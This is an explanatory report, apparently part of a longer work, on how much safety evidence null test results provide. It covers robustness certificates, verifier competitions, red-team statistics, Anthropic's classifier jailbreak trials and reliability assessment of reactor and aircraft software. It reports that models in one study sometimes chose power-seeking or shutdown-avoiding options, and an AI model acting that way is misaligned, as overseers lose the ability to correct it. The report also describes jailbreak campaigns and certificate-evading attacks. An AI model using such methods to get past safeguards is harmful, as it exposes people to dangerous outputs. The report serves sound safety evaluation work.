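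All these figures are averages over ordinary test pictures, as in the early privacy tests. Jung and Szyller looked for weak spots by mislabelling 1% of the training pictures, chosen because they were close to the border between two classes. After adversarial training, they took the pictures whose wrong labels the network had learned and tried to make it give the right answers with changes of up to 8/255. They succeeded with 91.10% of them, while ordinary attacks on correctly classified pictures succeeded 36.82% of the time. The result suggests that an average can hide very fragile cases. It is weaker evidence than the planted records in the privacy audits, because pushing a mislabelled dog back to "dog" should be easier than pushing a correctly labelled dog to "cat", and an attacker would not want to correct the network's mistakes.

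### Attacks that sidestep a certificate

Many verifiers model networks in exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic therefore describes a slightly different network from the one that runs. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used this difference to find inputs that contradicted the claims of a complete verifier. They also constructed networks that made another verifier give wrong results.

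Their counterexamples started from synthetic pictures, but *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) found adversarial examples within the certified radius of unaltered test pictures. Rounding errors are tiny and usually matter only where the network's top two scores are almost equal, so an accidental failure is unlikely. As with the bug in Lean, the risk is greater when the network's supplier might want to cheat.

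The organisers of VNN-COMP have faced the same problem. In earlier years they accepted a counterexample if it came close enough to violating the property, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both answers would count as correct. Since 2026 a counterexample has had to violate the property, with no tolerance, when one fixed version of a standard program runs the network. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but its answer can't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict in such borderline cases still depends on the software that runs the network.

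An attacker can also go beyond the certified distance without exploiting the arithmetic. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) describes the Shadow Attack, which makes large changes to a picture's colour values that are hard for people to notice. The classifier gives the altered picture a wrong label and also issues a certificate with a large radius. The theorem remains true, because it guarantees only that pictures close to the altered one would get the same wrong label. The flaw is in the specification, which uses numerical distance as a substitute for what people notice.

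A user who treats a large radius as a sign that the label is correct can therefore be badly misled. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) also points out that a certificate doesn't show whether a picture is clean or adversarial. Its attack uses the certificates to guide its search, since they give the distance a picture must move before its label can change. The attack found the smaller adversarial example 74% more often than comparable attacks did.

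### What verification tools can handle

VNN-COMP 2026 compared 13 tools on problems that researchers and companies proposed. α,β-CROWN won the main part of the competition. It settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample.

The networks ranged from a few hundred parameters to 138 million, but parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some networks with tens of millions of parameters had only two inputs. The 138-million-parameter network classifies ordinary photographs, and its tasks allowed changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 colour values. Transformers, the type of network behind current chatbots, are harder to verify. The two transformers in one benchmark had two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters, and classified only about 60% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. They were tested against changes of at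 most 1/255. Chatbots typically have more than a million times as many parameters.

The properties are inequalities between numbers. Many require the right class to keep the highest score when a picture changes slightly. Others concern ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has only five inputs, so a property can cover a whole range of flight situations. Some of these checks originally took days, and the competition now allows 116 seconds for each.

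The language benchmark shows how far such a property can be from the concern behind it. Two small networks classify sentences, one of them by whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. A separate language model turns each sentence into the 30 numbers that the networks receive. For each sentence, the benchmark's designers generated variants with the same meaning and drew the smallest box that contains all their numbers. A proof covers every point in the box, but it doesn't cover the language model, and a new way of asking the question may fall outside the box.

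The competition also gives a rough idea of how much a simple attack misses. One entrant, SuperSimple, combined projected gradient descent with basic bounds. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, or 27% as many. The 85% probably doesn't apply to other networks, because some benchmarks exclude problems that such an attack solves easily and one contains deliberately hidden counterexamples.

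That benchmark, SoundnessBench, exists because verifiers have bugs too. For most problems nobody knows the right answer in advance, so a false proof is discovered only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. SoundnessBench includes problems with hidden counterexamples, so a verifier that claims to prove one of them is known to be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave a wrong answer or failed to supply a required counterexample at least once. The winner did so once, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, did so 94 times. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no recorded errors, although its developers had built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In the longer term, the organisers want to require every tool to output its proofs so that users can check them instead of trusting the verifier.

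## Red-team tests of language models that find nothing

Nobody has a definition of a harmful answer precise enough for a proof, and verifiers can't handle networks as large as a chatbot's, so AI companies rely on red-teaming. In one method, testers give the model a benchmark, a fixed list of prompts that ask for something harmful, and count the harmful answers. The other method is a campaign, in which people or programs try many approaches and adjust each attempt based on the results of the last. A trick that gets past a model's safeguards is called a jailbreak.

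In a paper on red-team evaluations, Kaur calculates how much evidence of safety each method provides when it finds nothing. Kaur works for APIsec, a security company that may benefit from demand for more testing, but the calculations are simple and anyone can redo them.

### A clean benchmark

Kaur compares two hypotheses about a model's harm rate, the share of prompts that draw a harmful answer. An unsafe model has harm rate p. An acceptable one has half that rate, because a halving is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. If the prompts are independent, a model with harm rate p passes all n of them with probability (1 − p)^n, so the likelihood ratio of a clean benchmark is

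((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))^n

AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 prompts. Suppose an unsafe model responds harmfully to 0.1% of prompts and an acceptable one to 0.05%. The unsafe model would then produce no harmful responses on the full benchmark 59% of the time, compared with 77% for the acceptable one. If the two were equally likely beforehand, a clean result (likelihood ratio 0.77) lowers the probability that the model is unsafe only from 50% to 44%.

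Solving the formula for n gives the number of clean prompts needed to reduce the odds by a chosen factor. For small p, this is about 2 ln(factor)/p, so harms that are ten times rarer need ten times as many prompts. The last column of the table uses a simpler standard and gives the number of prompts at which an unsafe model would pass less than 5% of the time.

| Unsafe harm rate | Odds fall by 2 | Odds fall by 10 | Odds fall by 100 | Unsafe model passes under 5% of the time |
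|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 | 299,572 |

How much a clean test result must lower the odds that a model is unsafe depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, and the two are equally likely beforehand, the odds must fall by a factor of 100 before release makes sense. Kaur takes 100,000 independent prompts as a practical ceiling. With that many prompts, a benchmark that finds no harmful responses can't halve the odds if an unsafe model's harm rate is below about 0.0014%. Kaur argues that if help with weapons is that rare, developers should stop building larger benchmarks and look for other evidence. She doesn't claim that it is that rare, since the rates are largely unmeasured.

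She also compared eight public test suites with these requirements. The largest has 2,100 prompts. Seven of the eight meet the 5% standard for a harm rate of 1%, and none meets it for 0.1%. When used to compare two models, the suites have a 15% to 59% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. An 80% chance would take about 3,700 prompts per model. She considered only the suites' size, not the quality of their prompts, and assumed the same harm rates for all of them, even though one measures whether models refuse harmless requests and another is a multiple-choice quiz.

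### Other hypotheses and dependent prompts

The figure of 0.77 depends on what counts as acceptable. If an acceptable model is one that never gives a harmful answer, it always passes, and the ratio is 0.999^520, or 0.59. This is the lowest ratio any definition can give for 520 prompts with no harmful answers against a harm rate of 0.1%, and it still leaves a 37% chance that the model is unsafe. The stricter definition roughly halves the number of prompts needed to reduce the odds of an unsafe model by a given amount, which helps little when harms are rare.

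The choice of the unsafe rate matters much more. If it is 1% instead of 0.1%, and an acceptable model again has half that rate, the same failure-free result gives a ratio of 0.07. Someone unsure which rate to worry about can consider several at once. If harm rates of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% are equally likely at first, their probabilities after 520 prompts without a failure are 0.3%, 38% and 61%. This result practically rules out a model that fails on one prompt in a hundred, but it barely helps distinguish a failure rate of one in a thousand from one in ten thousand.

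Kaur also compares the strength of the evidence from a test with no failures and a test with exactly one. In the AdvBench example, one failure has a ratio of 1.54, so it favours the unsafe hypothesis somewhat more strongly than no failures favours the acceptable one. The two results are equally strong at a harm rate of about 0.133%, and above that rate, finding no failures is stronger evidence. At 1%, the rate in her main example, it carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure, on a logarithmic scale.

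That example is less surprising than it sounds, because both of the results it compares favour the acceptable model. If the unsafe model's failure rate is above about 0.27%, it would usually fail more than once in 520 prompts, so a single failure is evidence for the acceptable model. At 1%, one failure favours the acceptable model by a factor of 6.8, and no failures by a factor of 13.7. Kaur notes this reversal later in the paper. One failure counts against the model, but less strongly than no failures would count for it, only when the rate is between 0.133% and 0.27%. If acceptable means never failing, which is probably closer to what people want for help with weapons, one failure refutes the hypothesis that the model is acceptable, and a test with no failures is always weaker evidence than that.

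This assumes that the prompts are independent trials. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from a few templates, and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the others. The usual correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results within a template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts would count as about 153 independent prompts, and the ratio would rise from 0.77 to about 0.93. The correction is approximate, but positive correlation always weakens the evidence from a test that finds nothing.

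A benchmark also provides little evidence about prompts unlike the ones it contains. Kaur found that the prompts in AdvBench and a similar benchmark, HarmBench, resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 real users' questions. This is to be expected, because the benchmark prompts imitate attackers. A comparison with real attacks would be more useful, but she knows of no large public collection of them.

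### Why a campaign counts as one trial

If an expert sends a hundred prompts, adapting each to the previous answers, Kaur counts them as one trial. The prompts share one person's ideas, so they will all fail if the underlying idea can't work. An independent second trial needs another operator or a fresh start, with nothing carried over from the first. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the method in their own favour by counting every prompt as a trial.

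A longer campaign may be better evidence of safety because it is more likely to succeed against an unsafe model. Suppose a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, where "acceptable" might mean that only an unusually determined attacker gets through. The likelihood ratio of a failed campaign, for unsafe versus acceptable models, is then 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. A benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful responses to match this, if unsafe models respond harmfully to 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones to 0.05%. But if the campaign also breaks 85% of acceptable models, even five independent failures give a ratio of 0.13, which is slightly weaker evidence than the single failure in the first case.

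Kaur invented these rates for illustration. She writes that laboratories routinely build positive controls, which they could use to measure a real campaign's success rate, but that they almost never publish the result. The success rate against acceptable models is harder to estimate, because testers need models they can be confident are acceptable.

### Two trials of Anthropic's classifiers

In early 2025 Anthropic published the results of two trials that allow a rough check of how strongly a failed attack campaign supports the claim that a system is safe. The company had built Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that read the prompts sent to its chatbot Claude and Claude's answers, and block dangerous ones. It trained them on examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content.

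*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a private trial that offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's web page on the work, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), adds the results of a public trial that followed in February, with eight questions about chemical weapons.

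| | Private trial | Public trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active, of 405 invited | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) | about 3,700 |
| Duration | two months | seven days |
| Participants who got past every question | 0 | 4 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |

Attackers failed to jailbreak the public system for the first five days, then succeeded four times in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks universal and another borderline.

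The discovery of one universal jailbreak in the public trial is consistent with the private trial finding none. By the rule of three, finding none in 4,720 hours is compatible with a rate as high as one per 1,600 hours, which would mean two to three in the public trial. If each participant counts as one campaign, no successes among 183 people is compatible with a success rate of up to 1.6%, or five to six successes among 339. One discovery is well within both limits. Had the two systems and the two groups been exactly alike, a single discovery would have had a 44% chance of occurring in the public trial. The private trial was good evidence that universal jailbreaks took a lot of work to find, but it gave little reason to think none existed.

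The trials also differed in ways that probably made the public one easier for participants. The private trial tested a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The public trial apparently tested an improved version, whose refusal rate was only 0.38 percentage points above the unprotected model's. Participants in the public trial had an automatic grader that checked whether their answers were detailed enough, while those in the private trial mostly got one chance to resubmit a report after feedback. So the public result doesn't prove that the prototype had a universal jailbreak.

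The result also depended on how Anthropic defined a failure. The private trial produced 113 reports, and in nine of them the model answered more than six of the ten questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. The programmer Simon Willison objected that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues chose the strict definition because a non-expert would need reliable help with almost every step of making a weapon. They also disregarded a reported jailbreak that at first seemed universal, after tracing its success to a mistake in the deployment software. Excluding it was fair in a test of the classifiers, but an attacker could exploit such a mistake too.

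### Later tests

Also in 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that most of twelve published defences were far weaker than the defences' own tests had shown. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) treats non-adaptive attacks as only a baseline. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) also found a gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. It used 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed disguises almost never worked, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapted.

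Anthropic has continued to pay outsiders to attack its classifiers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report the results for four versions in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They count a vulnerability as high-risk if it lets an attacker get answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. This criterion partly meets Willison's objection.

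| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

The vulnerability counts are too small to establish Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that the production version is the most robust. At the last generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. At the two-stage version's rate, they would produce one or none nearly half the time. These calculations treat attempts as independent, which they aren't, so the evidence is even weaker. The trial of the production version also took only about 1,700 hours, less than half as many as either the original private trial or the public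 one. The improvement in usability is clearer, since this version refuses only 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

A footnote in the same paper reports that the paid participants found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but experts working outside the programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort. At least three of the four versions therefore had universal jailbreaks, and the programme found them in two. Two out of three is a very rough detection rate, and it is probably too high, because the flaws in the first two versions are known from the programme's own discoveries. Taken at face value, the rate gives the clean result for the production version a likelihood ratio of about one third.

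There is also good reason to expect vulnerabilities before a test begins. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, has found vulnerabilities in every system it has examined. In February 2026 it also announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Suppose someone is 95% sure that a system has a universal jailbreak, and a test then finds nothing. If that result is one third as likely when a jailbreak exists as when none does, they should still be 86% sure.

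In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. A developer can therefore learn more by asking how much effort a jailbreak takes than by asking whether one exists.

### How laboratories report null results

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker using FAR.AI's tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four models. The attacks found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000, a result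 it calls "not a certificate of safety".

The two models that broke are imperfect positive controls, because a well-defended model may have a kind of flaw that the tools can't find. FAR.AI also held back some of its attacks, and for some models a skilled attacker found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. Still, a reader can compare $14,000 with a particular attacker's budget, which they couldn't do if the report said only that testers found nothing.

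Developers' own reports usually don't give exact counts of both failures and trials. Kaur reviewed nine documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published between 2023 and 2025, and found only one result that included both. It came from Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. But the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, and the report doesn't give the number of harmful responses among all 1,640. Users receive individual responses, so they would want to know the rate per response. Cunningham and colleagues do better by reporting counts of both vulnerabilities and attempts, but their hundreds of thousands of attempts aren't independent trials, because people adapt their prompts.

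Kaur proposes a standard form with 22 entries for each category of harm. The most useful entries would probably be the trial unit and the detection rate on a positive control. Laboratories can easily fill in most of the others from data they already have.

The result of a red-team test depends on what counts as a failure. In June 2026 a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5. Eduard Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that Anthropic replied that some of the outputs didn't come from the model and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. Anthropic has since drafted a five-level severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The level depends on how much a jailbreak adds to attackers' existing tools, how many tasks it works on, and how easy it is to find and use. By this standard, a jailbreak that made a model find a famous software flaw would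 have been serious in 2021, before the flaw was public, but wouldn't count today. That is a reasonable way to measure danger, but it means that a report of no serious jailbreaks depends on the developer's judgement as well as on the tests.

### Forecasting from near misses

Kaur's limit on benchmarks applies to testers who only count failures. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a prompt the model refused in a test might still get a harmful answer one time in a thousand. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance of a harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability, and use it to predict failures in deployment from tests in which nothing went wrong.

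Testers can calculate the probability that a prompt produces a particular harmful text directly from the model's output probabilities. Otherwise they have to sample many answers to the same prompt. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and keep the ten highest scores. Extreme-value theory, which describes record highs, suggests that the top scores should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The researchers fit that line and extend it to the number of prompts expected in deployment.

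For example, suppose that among 1,000 test prompts, the top 1% have an elicitation probability p of at least one in a million, and the top 0.1% at least one in 10,000. At these thresholds, −ln p is 13.8 and 9.2, so going ten times further into the tail divides −ln p by 1.5. Two more steps at the same ratio give 6.1 and 4.1, or probabilities of 0.2% and 1.7%. The worst of 100,000 prompts should therefore succeed about 1.7% of the time, even though sampling one answer to each of the 1,000 test prompts would almost certainly have shown no successes.

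Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The misses could be very large. The average error on a logarithmic scale was equivalent to a factor of about 50, although the probabilities were mostly tiny. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time.

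The method also worked fairly well for behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. Jones and colleagues gave a model thousands of different standing instructions, such as to act as a sales or medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power or avoid shutdown. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, but by 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no instruction in the test had pushed the probability above 50%. Jones and colleagues caution that a model may behave differently when it isn't choosing from a list.

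This is a good answer to Kaur's limit for ordinary use, because near misses contain information that a count of failures leaves out. But the forecasts assume that prompts in deployment come from the same source as those in the test, that users don't adapt to the model, and that ten scores are enough to determine the shape of the tail. The largest deployments in the experiments were about a thousand times the size of the test, while real ones can involve billions of prompts a day. A red-team campaign violates the first two assumptions by design, so a forecast from the prompts that failed in Anthropic's private trial could have missed attacks that the public participants thought of later. Jones and colleagues suggest also running the forecast continuously on live traffic, which would include new attacks once people began trying them.

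## Reactor and aircraft software: combining testing with proof

Engineers who certify reactor and aircraft software have argued for decades about how much a test without failures can show. They usually worry about accidents rather than attacks, so testers can try to draw inputs from the same source as real operation. This makes the rule of three more applicable than it is to chatbots. But regulators ask for failure rates far lower than any practical test can confirm.

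### A billion hours without a failure

A common requirement for a critical system on an airliner is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that this is not excessive. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that just met the requirement would still have about a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

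A billion hours is about 114,000 years, and establishing a 95% bound by the rule of three would take three times as long. In the same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a stricter requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A system that just met it would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take about 114 years to appear.

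Testing faster than real time helps only if the system seldom has to act. A flight-control computer handles about ten inputs a second, which usually takes most of its computing power. Butler and Finelli calculate that 16 days of testing would be enough for a system that had one input a month, if each test took a tenth of a second. A reactor's shutdown system is closer to this case, so engineers state its requirement per demand, meaning each time it should shut the reactor down.

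Finding and fixing bugs during the test doesn't close the gap either, because the bugs that show up most often are found first. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, removing six bugs reduced a program's failure probability from nearly 1 per input to less than 1 in 1,000. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but the last of those bugs alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error about once in 5,000 years of running.

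### Even odds

Littlewood and Strigini asked what someone should expect from software that has run for t₀ hours without failing, if they have no other reason to trust it. Suppose failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate λ, and every rate seems equally likely beforehand. A program with rate λ survives t₀ hours with probability e^(−λt₀), so the clean run makes high rates much less plausible. Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours over the rates that remain plausible gives

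P(no failure for another t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. After 1,000 hours without failure, a system has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure, and a 10% chance of running another 9,000. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, one must first observe a billion such hours.

Someone with good reasons to trust the software can start from a more favourable belief, but the conclusion then depends almost entirely on that belief. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of an assessor who wants to show that the software has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only a thousand. That assessor has to more or less believe this before testing starts.

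A development method's good record on earlier projects is weaker evidence that it will succeed again than it seems. If the method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds on the next project is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or about 92% after ten successes. The formula applies only if the new project resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity between programs.

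The two researchers did not think that proofs solved the problem either, since the formal description in a proof may not match the real product. They wrote that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no proofs did so in 1993.

British nuclear guidelines did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants needed separate backup systems. Aviation authorities kept the billion-hour target for aircraft systems, but for software errors they prescribed good practice and documentation instead of a numerical limit. Littlewood and Strigini called this "some other, insufficient method of certification". *Design for Validation* quotes the head of avionics at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, who conceded that the authority could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320.

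The A320 has done well since, but its record can't confirm the target of one catastrophic software failure in a billion hours. By 2014 the series had made more than 62 million flights. Even if none of them had such a failure, the rule of three would limit the failure rate only to about 1 in 20 million flights, which is well short of the target.

### One tested channel and one simple channel

If engineers can't show that a single program is reliable enough, they can add a backup system. The Sizewell B nuclear plant in England has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary one runs about 100,000 lines of code, and its designers had to show only that it fails at most once in 1,000 demands. The secondary one is much simpler and doesn't depend on software.

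Two programs that each fail once in 1,000 demands will usually fail together more often than once in a million. Suppose 1% of demands are hard for both programs, and each program fails on a tenth of the hard ones and on none of the rest. Each program then fails on 1 demand in 1,000. Even if the two failures are independent on any given hard demand, both programs fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all demands, or 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times as often as multiplying their failure rates would suggest.

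In an experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Showing that a particular pair fails together less often would require measuring how often both fail at once, and Butler and Finelli note that this takes as much testing as the original problem. If two programs failed together once in ten million hours, a test lasting a century would most likely not detect it.

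Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way around this for plants like Sizewell B. They call the complex system channel A and the simple one channel B. They ask how likely B is to be imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand, rather than how often it fails. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect.

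The plant is unprotected only if both channels fail. A perfect B never fails, so this requires A to fail and B to be imperfect. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does. Then

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B

Multiplying the two probabilities in the last step is valid here, though it was a mistake with two ordinary programs, because whether B is perfect doesn't vary from one demand to the next. A hard demand makes A more likely to fail, and might make an imperfect B more likely to fail too, but it can't put a fault into B. So if p_A and p_B are known, learning that A has failed on some demand doesn't change the probability that B is perfect. With p_A = 1/1,000 and p_B = 1/100, the bound is 1 in 100,000.

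The two kinds of evidence now support different factors. Failed searches for failures support p_A, and Littlewood and Rushby think that random testing can give credible values down to about 1 in 10,000. By the rule of three, that takes about 30,000 clean demands, which must occur in the test as often as they do in operation. Proof, analysis and clean tests support p_B. (Either channel can also shut the reactor down needlessly, so a second channel increases the number of false alarms.)

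### What the product leaves out

Nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and an assessor's doubts about them may be linked. Suppose the assessor thinks it equally likely that the designers understood the plant well or badly. If they understood it well, p_A is 0.0002 and p_B is 0.002. If they understood it badly, p_A is 0.0018 and p_B is 0.018. The averages are still 1/1,000 and 1/100, but the average of the product is 1.64 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 100,000. So the argument deals with demands that are hard for both channels, but not with the possibility that one misunderstanding may have led to faults in both.

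Littlewood and Rushby account for this by adding a probability C that some common cause defeats both channels, so the bound becomes roughly C + p_A × p_B. They suggest 1 in 100,000 for C, which is also the limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for common causes. The total in the example then doubles to 2 in 100,000. Improving the channels further would help little. If p_A and p_B were both 1 in 10,000, their product would be 1 in 100 million, and nearly all the remaining risk would come from C.

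Such a common cause affected an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. Two of its engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the healthier one was supposed to send the commands. Both had known faults, and the one rated healthier could not send anything. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer used its signal only if both pump computers had failed. The mistake was in the rules for rating a computer's health, so a proof that each program followed its requirements would not have revealed it.

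For this reason Littlewood and Rushby define perfection as the absence of critical failures, not as having a correct proof. They consider values of p_B between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible, but admit that nobody had experience assessing such a number. The bound replaces a measurement that would take far too long with a judgement about one simple device, so it is useful only if people can make that judgement well.

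### Reasoning from partial beliefs

Conservative Bayesian inference applies the same idea to a single program. Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a starting probability for every possible failure rate. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, object that an assessor who must supply all of these will invent some, and that the invented ones can dominate the result when failures are rare. An assessor might be able to defend only one statement, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The conservative method uses the worst conclusion that follows from any set of starting probabilities consistent with that statement.

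For example, suppose that an assessor is 90% sure that a program has no faults, and has no idea how often it would fail if it had some. It then completes 1,000 flights without a failure. The least favourable assumption about the next 1,000 flights is that a faulty version would have had about a 49% chance of surviving the first 1,000. With a lower chance, the test would probably have exposed it, and with a higher one, it would be less likely to fail later. The probability of 1,000 more clean flights is then

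(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.49²) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.49) ≈ 97%

Without the assessor's initial 90% confidence, the same test gave even odds. With it, the worst-case chance of another 9,000 failure-free flights is 93%. Over the whole life of a fleet, that chance falls to about 90%, which is the confidence the assessor started with.

Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, believe this explains how aircraft certification works. Following the prescribed practices justifies some confidence that the software has no faults. Around 1,000 test flights then justify a few months of service with a small fleet, and experience from those months justifies further service with a larger one. This account is plausible, but it means that early passenger flights also serve as tests, and the lifetime risk still depends on the initial confidence. The paper proposes estimating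 that confidence by asking certifiers how many of 100 approved systems they would expect ever to fail, or by counting how many approved systems have failed.

Conservative Bayesian inference is less cautious than its name suggests. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) stress that the worst starting belief for one claim is not the worst for another, and that even a slight correlation between failures can change the answer considerably. Their later paper, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), examines records that count a self-driving car's failures without distinguishing dangers its safety monitor missed from false alarms. Assessors who try to use such records cautiously may still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

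### Attacks on verified software

Two studies give evidence on how often proved software is perfect, because they searched hard for bugs in it. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions. Their tool, Csmith, generated random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results, since a disagreement means at least one compiler is wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

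One of the compilers tested was CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof that the compiled code does what the source program specifies. The wrong code came from parts of CompCert that the proof did not cover. Two other bugs came from its mathematical model of the PowerPC processor, which left out the limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The developers fixed the bugs the testing team reported, and Regehr, a member of that team, writes that they could find no more wrong-code bugs in the version current when they finished the paper. They never found one in CompCert's proved optimisation stages, but found many in the optimisation stages of the other compilers.

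This null result is unusually strong because the same tool had found wrong-code bugs in every other compiler it tested and in earlier versions of CompCert, which showed that it could detect them. The test also didn't rely on CompCert's own definition of C, so it could have exposed a mistake in the specification as well as one in the proof.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017) examined three verified systems that keep data consistent across several computers. They found 16 bugs by reading the code and testing it, and none was in the protocols that the proofs covered. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. Some of the bugs crashed servers or caused wrong results.

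Both studies suggest that proofs work very well for the code they cover, and that most of the remaining risk lies at the edges of that code. This makes small values of p_B harder to justify, because p_B has to include the risk at those edges. All three distributed systems were imperfect, although they were research prototypes and far more complicated than a device that shuts down a reactor. A safety assessor would also ignore bugs that can't cause a critical failure.

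### When AI writes the proofs

Most software remains unverified because verification takes so much work. The best-known verified operating-system kernel, seL4, has about 10,000 lines of C, and its developers reported in 2009 that the proof had taken about 20 person-years. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes the absence of verification from everyday engineering more to the labour of writing proofs by hand than to any limit of the theory.

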